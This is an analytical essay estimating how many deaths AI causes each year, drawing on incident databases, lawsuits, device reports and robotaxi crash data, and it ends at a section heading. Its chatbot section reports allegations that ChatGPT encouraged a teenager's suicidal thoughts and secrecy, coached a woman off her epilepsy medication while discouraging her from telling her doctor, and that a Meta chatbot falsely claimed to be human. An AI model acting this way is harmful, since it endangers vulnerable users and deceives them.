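# Could deaths caused by AI rise tenfold or a hundredfold?

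## What counts as a death caused by AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, answer questions about symptoms and help armies choose targets. Each use can kill people if the system's output is wrong or if someone misuses a correct output. How many people die because of AI each year, and could that number grow tenfold or a hundredfold?

The question goes back to a late 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. One commenter thought human extinction from AI extremely unlikely but still expected its "body count" to rise by at least "an order or magnitude or two". The original poster, who had once helped to buy up loose anti-aircraft missiles in Libya, replied that the harm weapons cause is proportional to their number, while the link between software and death is tenuous. Neither gave a figure for the deaths AI was causing at the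 time or said when the rise would come.

### Tenfold and a hundredfold

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two orders are a factor of a hundred. If AI caused 50 deaths a year (an invented figure), a rise of one order would bring the yearly total to 500, and a rise of two orders would bring it to 5,000. If AI caused 5,000 deaths a year, the same rises would bring the total to 50,000 and 500,000. We therefore can't convert the commenter's prediction into a number of deaths without a baseline, which here is the yearly number of AI-caused deaths in 2025 and 2026.

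A tenfold or hundredfold rise in deaths can be less dramatic than it sounds. A toll that doubles every year grows tenfold in log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years and a hundredfold in about 6.6. If it doubles every two years, those rises take about 6.6 and 13.3 years. Over a decade, a tenfold rise requires growth of about 26% a year, and a hundredfold rise about 58%. A prediction that deaths will rise by "an order of magnitude or two" is therefore hard to get wrong if it gives no date.

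"Body count" can also mean a running total. If AI killed the same number of people every year, the total after ten years would be ten times the total after one, even though nothing had got worse. A yearly toll avoids this problem because it rises only when more people die per year.

### Which deaths go into the baseline

As a working definition, a death is caused by AI if it would not have happened, or not when it did, without the output or action of an AI system.

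The count depends first on what qualifies as an AI system. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, defines an AI model as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Because the system must infer, the definition covers an insulin pump that learned its dosing from patients' data but not one that follows a fixed formula. Plenty of deadly software follows fixed rules, and including it would raise the baseline.

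The phrase "would not have happened without" includes deaths in which AI was one of several contributing causes. This is more useful than counting only deaths with AI as the sole cause, which would exclude almost all of them, because somebody switched the system on and somebody else could usually have stepped in. The European Commission (2025) takes the same approach in its draft guidelines on serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, which treat an incident as a cause when the harm, in the particular form it took, would not have occurred otherwise. The Commission also accepts indirect causes, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system.

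Two other definitions are worded more narrowly, but both interpret "direct" harm loosely. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 recorded incidents, requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, but includes cases in which a human overseer failed to catch the system's mistake. Nathan Summers and Sergio Coronado define a "killer AI" as one that, by design or by circumstance, directly leads to physical harm or death, according to the summary in the Mercatus Center's *On Defining "Killer AI"*. They want this to cover virtual systems, which can't physically injure anyone themselves. The wide reading suits a baseline better because much of what AI does is give advice that a person then follows.

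The test has drawbacks. One death can have several causes that meet it (the software, a tired nurse, a bad road), so counts of deaths "caused by AI" and "caused by negligence" overlap and can't be added together. Read literally, the test also includes coincidences. A falling branch might kill a courier on a street chosen by a route planner, and the courier would have lived without the planner's output. A sensible tally would exclude that death, because the planner presumably steers as many couriers away from falling branches as towards them.

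Cases are harder to classify when a person uses AI as a tool. Suppose a poisoner gets a recipe from a chatbot. If the same person would have found the recipe in a library that afternoon and used it in the same way, the chatbot made no difference and the death is not AI-caused. California's law has a cruder version of this rule, which excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. If the recipe was publicly available but the poisoner would never have found it without the chatbot, the death is AI-caused, even though the law's definition of catastrophe would exclude it.

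Deaths caused by AI can be intentional or unintentional. Hoffmann sorts AI harm into six mechanisms, three of them intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of systems built for something else, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system does damage simply because of the setting it is used in. Military targeting falls under systems built to do harm, and it can kill people without any malfunction. A count of accidents alone would leave out such deaths, but the definition above includes them if the target would have survived without the AI. An army that uses AI to pick a building might have bombed the same building anyway, in which case the deaths would not count.

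Hoffmann also warns that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Separating killings from accidents this way will, if anything, undercount the killings.

Unlike a direct death, a statistical death can't be tied to a particular person or date. If smoke from a power station raises a city's yearly deaths from 8,000 to 8,010, it has killed ten people, but no doctor could identify any of them. Chance alone moves such a total by about 90 in a typical year (roughly the square root of 8,000), so nobody would notice the ten extra deaths without a model of how smoke affects lungs. Deaths from the power that AI data centres use would be statistical too. Strictly, they fall outside the definition, because the harm comes from running the machine and not from its output, so estimates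 of them need a wider sense of "AI-caused". Case records are little help in counting them. Hoffmann lists energy consumption among the harms that rarely appear as individual incidents.

Gross deaths are the deaths AI causes, and net deaths are gross deaths minus the deaths AI prevents. If a fleet of self-driving cars kills 10 people in a year and saves 30 whom human drivers would have killed, it causes 10 gross deaths and minus 20 net deaths. The net figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to allow the fleet. But a tenfold or hundredfold rise has a clear meaning only for gross deaths. Multiplying minus 20 net deaths by ten gives minus 200, which means 200 lives saved, and if the net figure starts at one, a few unlucky crashes are enough to raise it tenfold. Gross deaths can rise tenfold while fewer people die overall.

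### Where lawmakers draw the line

The American lawmakers who have written about AI catastrophe define it by the harm from a single event rather than a yearly total. California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

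The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Lawful activity of the federal government is exempt.

The current definitions in New York's RAISE Act, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), set the same threshold of "more than fifty people" and take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's definition, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical, takes effect the same day. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these three states as having enacted laws of this type.

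Older figures still circulate. An earlier draft of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more, according to the National Law Review, but the legislature has since replaced that text.

It would be a mistake to read the number 50 as a death toll. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that maims 51 people and kills nobody is over the line. Deaths that come one at a time never reach it: a chatbot that contributed to 5,000 separate suicides in a year would not have produced a single catastrophe in this sense. The limit on training compute narrows things further. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and many of the recorded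 incidents involve single-purpose systems that no frontier law would touch. (California's protections for whistleblowers are a little wider. They use the same 50-person line, but Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows it applied to any foundation model, meaning any general-purpose model trained on broad data.)

Other thresholds are as low as one death. In California, a single death can count as a "critical safety incident" if it results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the EU's AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident", whether the system led to it directly or indirectly.

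### One invented death

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to rank patients' messages by urgency. A 58-year-old man writes that his jaw and left arm ache. The system ranks his message as routine, and a nurse whose job is to check the ranking approves it. The man dies of a heart attack that night. Seven in ten such patients survive if an ambulance comes in time.

The man's death counts if AI only has to be a contributing cause, but not if it has to be the sole cause, since his arteries and the nurse also played a part. Under Hoffmann's scheme, his death would have two mechanisms, an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. It would not appear in a tally of intended killings. If a hacker had changed the ranking to kill him, it would appear in that tally and be left out of the one for accidents.

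This patient is hard to classify as a direct or a statistical death. He has a name, but three in ten patients like him die even with an ambulance, so nobody can know whether one would have saved him. The Commission's draft counts a harm if it would more likely than not have been avoided, so with a 70% chance of rescue he counts as one whole death. If the chance had been 40%, neither he nor any patient like him would count, even though the system would have killed 40 of every hundred. A statistical estimate would record 0.7 of a death in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

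This assumes that without the system a nurse would have read his message the same evening. If messages used to wait until morning, he would have died anyway, and the AI didn't cause his death. If the AI did cause his death but saved two other patients that week by moving them to the front of the queue, the clinic's gross toll is one and its net toll is minus one. No version comes close to being covered by the catastrophe laws.

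### A formula for the yearly toll

The deaths to expect from AI in a year come from two sources, everyday use and rare disasters:

*yearly deaths = the sum over uses of (exposure × death rate among the exposed × attributable share) + the sum over possible disasters of (yearly probability × death toll)*

Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in units such as miles driven, weekly users or targets struck. The death rate is the number of deaths per unit of exposure, from any cause, among the people the use reaches (for a car, pedestrians as well as passengers). The attributable share is the fraction of those deaths that the system caused. In the second sum, each possible disaster has a probability of happening in a given year and a number of people it would kill.

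Suppose patients send two million messages a year to systems like the clinic's, and for every 100,000 messages, 50 patients die within a month. That would be 1,000 deaths a year, nearly all of which would have happened anyway. If the systems caused 1% of those deaths, they caused ten.

The share is usually the hardest of the three numbers to find. One way to estimate it is to compare death rates with and without the system. If the rate is 50 per 100,000 with the system and would have been 49.5 without it, the share is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. This comparison gives a net share, which can be negative, because any lives the system saves also lower the death rate. Finding the gross share, which doesn't subtract lives saved, requires examining deaths case by case.

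Because the three terms are multiplied together, the death toll can rise tenfold even if no single term does. For example, it would rise about tenfold if exposure and the attributable share each grew by a factor of about 3.2. If exposure rose tenfold but the attributable share fell to a tenth of its earlier value, the toll would not change.

A possible disaster with a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and a toll of 100,000 would add 100 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the clinics, but in 999 years out of 1,000 it would cause none. A pattern in which a few huge events account for much of the total is called a heavy tail. Someone who compared a forecast of 110 expected deaths with a recorded baseline of ten would report an elevenfold rise even if nothing had changed.

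## Deaths recorded in incident databases, device reports and lawsuits

The most direct way to find a baseline is to count the deaths that people have publicly linked to a particular AI system. This count is narrower than the working definition because it misses deaths that nobody linked to AI. It is also looser because many of the links are only alleged.

### How the databases collect cases

Three public collections track AI incidents, meaning reported events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which groups all reports about one event into a single incident and held about 1,000 incidents in early 2025. The AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is similar but also covers automated systems that don't use AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs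 a monitor that uses an AI classifier to sort news articles into incidents and label their severity, with "death" as one of the labels.

All three depend on publicity. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian will probably be in the news the same day, but if a hospital's software misjudges the dose for a patient who was already very ill, there may be no article to submit or classify.

For *Death by AI*, a survey from the University of Oulu in Finland, Tuovinen searched all three collections in the spring of 2025. Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for "death" and related words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide", then added incidents that the OECD monitor labels as deaths. The results include near misses and fall into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents.

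Robots were by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents, but many of these did not involve AI. Factory robots typically follow conventional programs, and surgeons steer surgical robots by remote control. Well over 30 of the incidents were fatal crashes of cars with self-driving features, the vast majority of them Teslas. It is often unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on at the time. Some critics suspect that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch itself off when a crash is imminent, which would make this harder to determine. The tally is also a poor guide to which cars are safest because, unlike crash rates, it doesn't account for how many cars of each make are on the road.

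Another 15 or so incidents were military. In several, a human operated the weapon remotely with no AI involved, and in almost all, a human decided to attack. Tuovinen names two possible exceptions, an attack by Kargu-2 drones in Libya and Russia's use of KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine. The number of incidents is a poor guide to the death toll, because one entry can cover a single drone strike or a whole bombing campaign.

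The "essential services" category covers systems that are meant to protect people but fail to, or endanger them instead. Examples include a gunfire detector that played a part in a police operation in which a teenager died, an algorithm that set staffing levels in a care home, and a system that ranked patients waiting for a liver. Tuovinen could not always tell what part AI had played in these cases either.

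"Hazardous guidance" consists mainly of incidents in which navigation apps sent people to their deaths or chatbots gave unsafe information. In most of the chatbot incidents, nobody is known to have acted on the information. The exception is a family who, according to an anecdotal report, went to hospital after relying on an AI-generated guide to wild mushrooms.

The recommendation incidents mostly concern social media. Families blamed TikTok or Instagram for deaths by accident or suicide, and two reports blamed YouTube for helping to radicalise terrorists. Tuovinen notes that a handful of such reports can't prove a causal link. The survey's "conversational agents" category, meaning chatbots that act as companions, includes two suspected suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II by a man whom a chatbot had encouraged.

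Tuovinen also reviewed 84 academic papers on AI, ethics and death, and found that they focused on other topics, namely how AI might prolong life, whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone, and chatbots that imitate the dead. The papers rarely mentioned social media algorithms. Tuovinen describes the survey as tentative, since one person did all the sorting and neither search was meant to be exhaustive.

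### Deaths linked to chatbots

The figure of two suicides was too low even at the time, because at least three more people whose suicides are now linked to chatbots had already died. Their cases became public only later. In one case, the parents found their daughter's conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, five months after her death.

Press reports, police statements and court filings now link at least 41 deaths to chatbots:

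| | 2023–2024 | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| People killed by a chatbot user, or allegedly so | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| Deaths after following a chatbot's advice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other accidents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 20 | 18 |

In the "other" accident, a 76-year-old man fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet a woman who was in fact a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had repeatedly claimed to be real.

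Recorded suicides probably fell in 2026 because cases take time to come to light. Families may need months to find the conversations and longer to sue. One Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over a death in 2025. Killings come to light faster because police search suspects' devices. Recorded killings rose from five to 14, mostly because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, which accounts for eight of the deaths.

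The strength of the link between AI and these deaths varies a lot. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had affirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Those two people might plausibly have lived if the replies had been different. In Florida, prosecutors said that a man accused of killing two doctoral students had asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. An answer might help someone hide a killing, but it's hard to see how it would cause one. The table includes both cases.

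Lawsuits are an even worse unit for counting deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a single week of October 2026 in which eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued the company. The states coordinated their suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week. One concerned the death of a 15-year-old boy, and the other two concerned mental health harms. Some lawsuits also end without a finding about the cause. Character.AI, a company that offers companion chatbots, settled several families' cases in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida.

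### What chat logs can establish

Chatbot cases, unlike most of the others, often leave a complete written record of what the system produced. Three of them show how far such a record helps to establish a cause.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), Adam mentions suicide 213 times in the logs and ChatGPT mentions it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.

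The totals also count replies that mention suicide when giving a helpline number, so individual replies are better evidence. According to his parents, Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it out of sight. If this is accurate, ChatGPT discouraged one of the most likely ways for someone to have stopped him.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. That last point may matter for liability, but it has no bearing on whether he would have died without ChatGPT. His history does have a bearing, since it makes a suicide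 without ChatGPT more likely. But most people who have suicidal thoughts never kill themselves, and the working definition also covers a death that would otherwise have come later. On the public evidence his death plausibly counts, and nobody can say so with certainty. (OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.)

On February 10, 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, left eight people dead, six of them young children. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts that featured scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence. The company's leaders decided not to alert them. OpenAI said the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious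 physical harm. After Canadian ministers summoned its executives and threatened new rules, the company changed its guidelines on when to notify the police.

The main accusation is that people at OpenAI failed to pass on a warning. This is serious, but it concerns a decision by managers rather than the output or action of an AI system. The reported posts are evidence of what the shooter had in mind, but they don't show that ChatGPT's replies made the attack more likely. If the shooter had written the same things in a private diary, nobody would have had a chance to report them. Unless further evidence from the logs shows otherwise, these eight deaths belong in a count of deaths linked to AI but not in a strict count of deaths it caused. There is a stronger case for including the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, in the strict count because the logs contain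 practical advice that ChatGPT gave shortly before the attack.

The third case concerns medical advice. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took medication to prevent epileptic seizures. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she spent most of her time at home for fear of having a seizure in public, regarded ChatGPT as a friend and by 2025 was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. After Amazon laid her off, she worried that problems with her memory and speech would keep her from finding another job, and she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose.

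Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the drug, later sped it up, described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on February 12, 2026. Her parents sued in October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

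WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times examined the logs and found she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. Her repeated questions are good evidence that the replies mattered, because someone whose mind was made up would be unlikely to keep asking. A firm "call your doctor today" might have worked on any of those occasions.

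It is harder to show that the lower dose killed her. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also happens to people who take their medication as prescribed, and she had had frequent seizures for years. Stopping the drug very likely raised her risk, so a statistical estimate would include a fraction of her death, perhaps a large fraction.

OpenAI's position on such advice is clearer from an earlier suit over 19-year-old Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose in May 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT recommended the combination of substances he took the day he died. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, a spokesperson replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Withdrawing that version may prevent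 later deaths, but it doesn't affect whether the version caused Nelson's death.

### Reports on medical devices

Software that reads scans or adjusts doses falls under a different reporting system. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death. Hospitals must also report such deaths, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database.

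The "may have" standard is deliberately low, to help spot faults early. A report means that somebody suspected a device, and the FDA cautions that it is not proof of cause. Nobody can calculate a death rate from the reports alone, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how many patients used the device without trouble.

AI makes both problems worse. To find the relevant reports, a researcher has to match them against the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices, and a match can still be misleading. If the battery of an AI-controlled pump fails and the patient dies, the report will match even though the AI played no part in the death. Tuovinen points out that most surgical robots, which can appear in reports of deaths during operations, are not controlled by AI.

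The opposite error, failing to report a death that a device helped cause, is probably more common. Suppose a program overlooks a small tumour on a scan, a radiologist agrees with it, and the patient dies of cancer two years later. The death certificate will give cancer as the cause, and people may never realise that a device was involved. This kind of fault is harder to notice than a broken pump because a wrong answer from a diagnostic program looks just like a right one. Reports to regulators can therefore reveal a pattern of faults in a product, but they can't establish even a minimum or maximum for the yearly number of deaths caused by medical AI.

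### A forecast of six to eleven times more incidents

If recorded incidents are a rough guide to deaths, a forecast of incidents should help show whether deaths could rise tenfold. In January 2026, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon projected that the AI Incident Database will record six to eleven times as many incidents a year by 2030. That is growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years, a range that includes the 58% needed for a hundredfold rise in a decade.

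The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. It assumes that incidents happen independently of each other at some expected yearly rate, and that this rate is multiplied by the same factor every year. Recorded incidents began to climb much faster around 2021, so the team added a break in that year. In symbols, a model of this type is

*log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)*

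Up to 2021 the last term is zero, so the expected number of incidents grows by a factor of e^b each year. After that it grows by a factor of e^(b + c) each year. If growth rose from 10% a year to 50%, *b* would be about 0.10 and *c* about 0.31. The team gave recent years extra weight, scaled up the incomplete count for the latest year, and ran many randomised simulations to get a range of outcomes.

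The team tested the model on the years 2022 to 2024 by fitting it to earlier data, predicting three years ahead and comparing the predictions with what happened. It made the same comparison for a naive forecast that extends the recent average. The model did not outperform the naive forecast every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

This is modest support, because three years is a short test and a model that assumes exponential growth will beat a flat line in a year of rapid growth. Placing the break in 2021 also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster that year could not have known that a lasting change had just begun. The team acknowledges that its model has incidents rising indefinitely, whereas growth should level off once most people and companies have adopted AI.

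Even if the projection is right, deaths won't necessarily rise with it, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look. According to the forecasting team, one person compiled half of the reports in the database. If that person found twice as many next year and everyone else found the same number, the total would grow by 50% even if no more incidents had happened. New reporting rules or greater press interest in AI could have a similar effect.

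The forecast also does not measure severity, so a fake video of a politician and a fatal crash each count as one incident. It projects the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024. Suppose that 20 of them had involved a death (an invented figure). If fake videos and scams then raised the total sixfold, to 1,400, the number of fatal incidents could still be 20.

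Deaths can also rise without a rise in the number of incidents. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is one incident with eight deaths, and an attack that killed 800 people would still be one incident. The team rightly describes its results as a forecast of recorded incidents, not of all AI harm.

### A low and a high figure

The case records do allow a rough estimate of recorded deaths per year, leaving out war, where the evidence is of another kind.

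The high figure includes every death linked to AI, even if the link is unproven. Chatbots account for 20 deaths a year, based on the 2025 total. For cars, "well over 30" fatal crashes might mean 36 over the nine years since the first known death with Autopilot in 2016, or about four a year. Tuovinen gives no totals for essential services, hazardous guidance and algorithmic recommendations, but each had clearly fewer incidents than the 50-odd for robots. If each category had 50 incidents over ten years, with one death per incident, together they would add 15 deaths a year. This is a generous estimate, since many of those incidents killed nobody.

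The low figure counts only deaths that would probably not have happened without the AI. No study has measured what fraction of the recorded cases meets that condition, so the one in four used here is a judgement. It is based on how many of the killers could have killed without a chatbot, how many of the people who died by suicide had been at risk for years, and how often nobody knows whether Autopilot was on. Applying that fraction gives five chatbot deaths and one car death. The low figure includes no deaths from the other three categories, because AI's role in them is so often unclear.

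| Recorded deaths per year, around 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 5 | 20 |
| Cars with self-driving features | 1 | 4 |
| Essential services, guidance and recommendations | 0 | 15 |
| Medical devices | no usable figure | no usable figure |
| Total, rounded | about 6 | about 40 |

Using 2026 instead of 2025 would barely change the totals, since the records already link 18 deaths to chatbots by November. The result depends more on the judgement that one in four of the chatbot and car deaths passes the test. If half passed, the low figure would be 12.

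A tenfold rise would bring the yearly total to about 60 using the low figure or 400 using the high one, and a hundredfold rise would bring it to about 600 or 4,000. Some of that rise could come from better detection rather than more deaths. More than a billion people use AI, and a death enters these records only if a relative, police officer or journalist thinks to look at the conversations.

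## Crash statistics for self-driving cars

Waymo, one large operator of self-driving cars, publishes how many miles its cars drive, a measure of exposure that most case records lack. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rate that we can compare with the rate for human drivers and apply to any number of future miles. The official crash figures cover every crash involving an automated car, whoever was to blame, so they are broader than the working definition of "AI-caused".

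### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise can steer and control speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving under certain conditions and needs nobody at the wheel. Level 3 cars, which sometimes ask a human to intervene, are very rare, and Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, don't exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.)

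Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars need separate counts because they cause deaths in different ways. Driver assistance is often dangerous because it usually works, so drivers stop paying attention and miss its mistakes. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). A driverless car doesn't rely on a driver's attention, but it also has no driver to correct its mistakes.

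The reporting rules differ too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has collected crash reports on both kinds since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. For driverless cars, property damage can be enough to require a report. Level 2 crashes must be reported only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies don't have to report miles driven for either kind.

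The Dawn Project (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of Tesla, used NHTSA data to count 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths involving Tesla's systems in the US from 2021 to April 2026. That is about 12 deaths a year, three times the rough figure of four a year from the incident databases.

Even this figure is probably too low for driver assistance as a whole, because it leaves out other manufacturers, who often don't know when their customers crash. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators called after a month. Tesla's cars send back more data, but a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office.

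The count for driverless cars is much smaller. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that companies reported no fatal Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The first fatal crash involving a driverless car happened in San Francisco in January 2025, according to NBC Bay Area. (An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but it had a safety driver.) At least two more people have died since, one in September 2025 and one in August 2026.

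### What "involved in" leaves open

In the September 2025 crash, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo turned off the road to park, and the impact threw the rider in front of a second car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In the August 2026 crash, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). On these accounts, neither death meets the working definition unless a human driving in the Waymo's place would have avoided the collision.

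A self-driving car can also help cause a crash without touching anything. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers complained of back pain. If they had died, AI would have been a cause of their deaths.

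That crash is one of 78 that Understanding AI reviewed, covering every driverless Waymo crash from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone ran into it from another direction in 24. In two crashes nobody hit the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. These results fit a larger analysis for NHTSA, Wiacek's (2026) *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, which covered 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles. The vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the automation on.

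Companies write these crash reports themselves and could slant them in their cars' favor, but it would be hard to disguise who hit whom in a rear-end collision. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was or may have been the main contributor in 10 (about 16%) of 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos that were serious enough to report to the police.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

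| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating how many lives robotaxis save if they replace average drivers. The better safety features of newer cars explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. In a separate analysis of insurance claims, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

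When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out freeways for both. It gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also divides the police figure for human injury crashes by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. This raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

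The three researchers in the IIHS study instead dealt with under-reporting by reading the crash reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

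This agreement is reassuring because the two methods make different assumptions, but some of their estimates differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS estimate is 1.27, partly because it covers the whole urban area and includes only reported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 90% lower than human drivers' by its own method and 76% lower by the IIHS method. The IIHS researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

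Nearly half of the Waymos in the institute's sample of 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. This is a real benefit as long as robotaxis don't add too many empty miles to the roads.

None of this necessarily applies to other companies. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The fourfold gap may be misleading, since companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. If only 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate in the IIHS study. The true share is probably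 higher than 22%, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage in June 2025. Tesla's robotaxis may well be worse than human drivers, but 14 crashes with heavily redacted reports are too little evidence to be sure.

### Why 271 million miles say little about deaths

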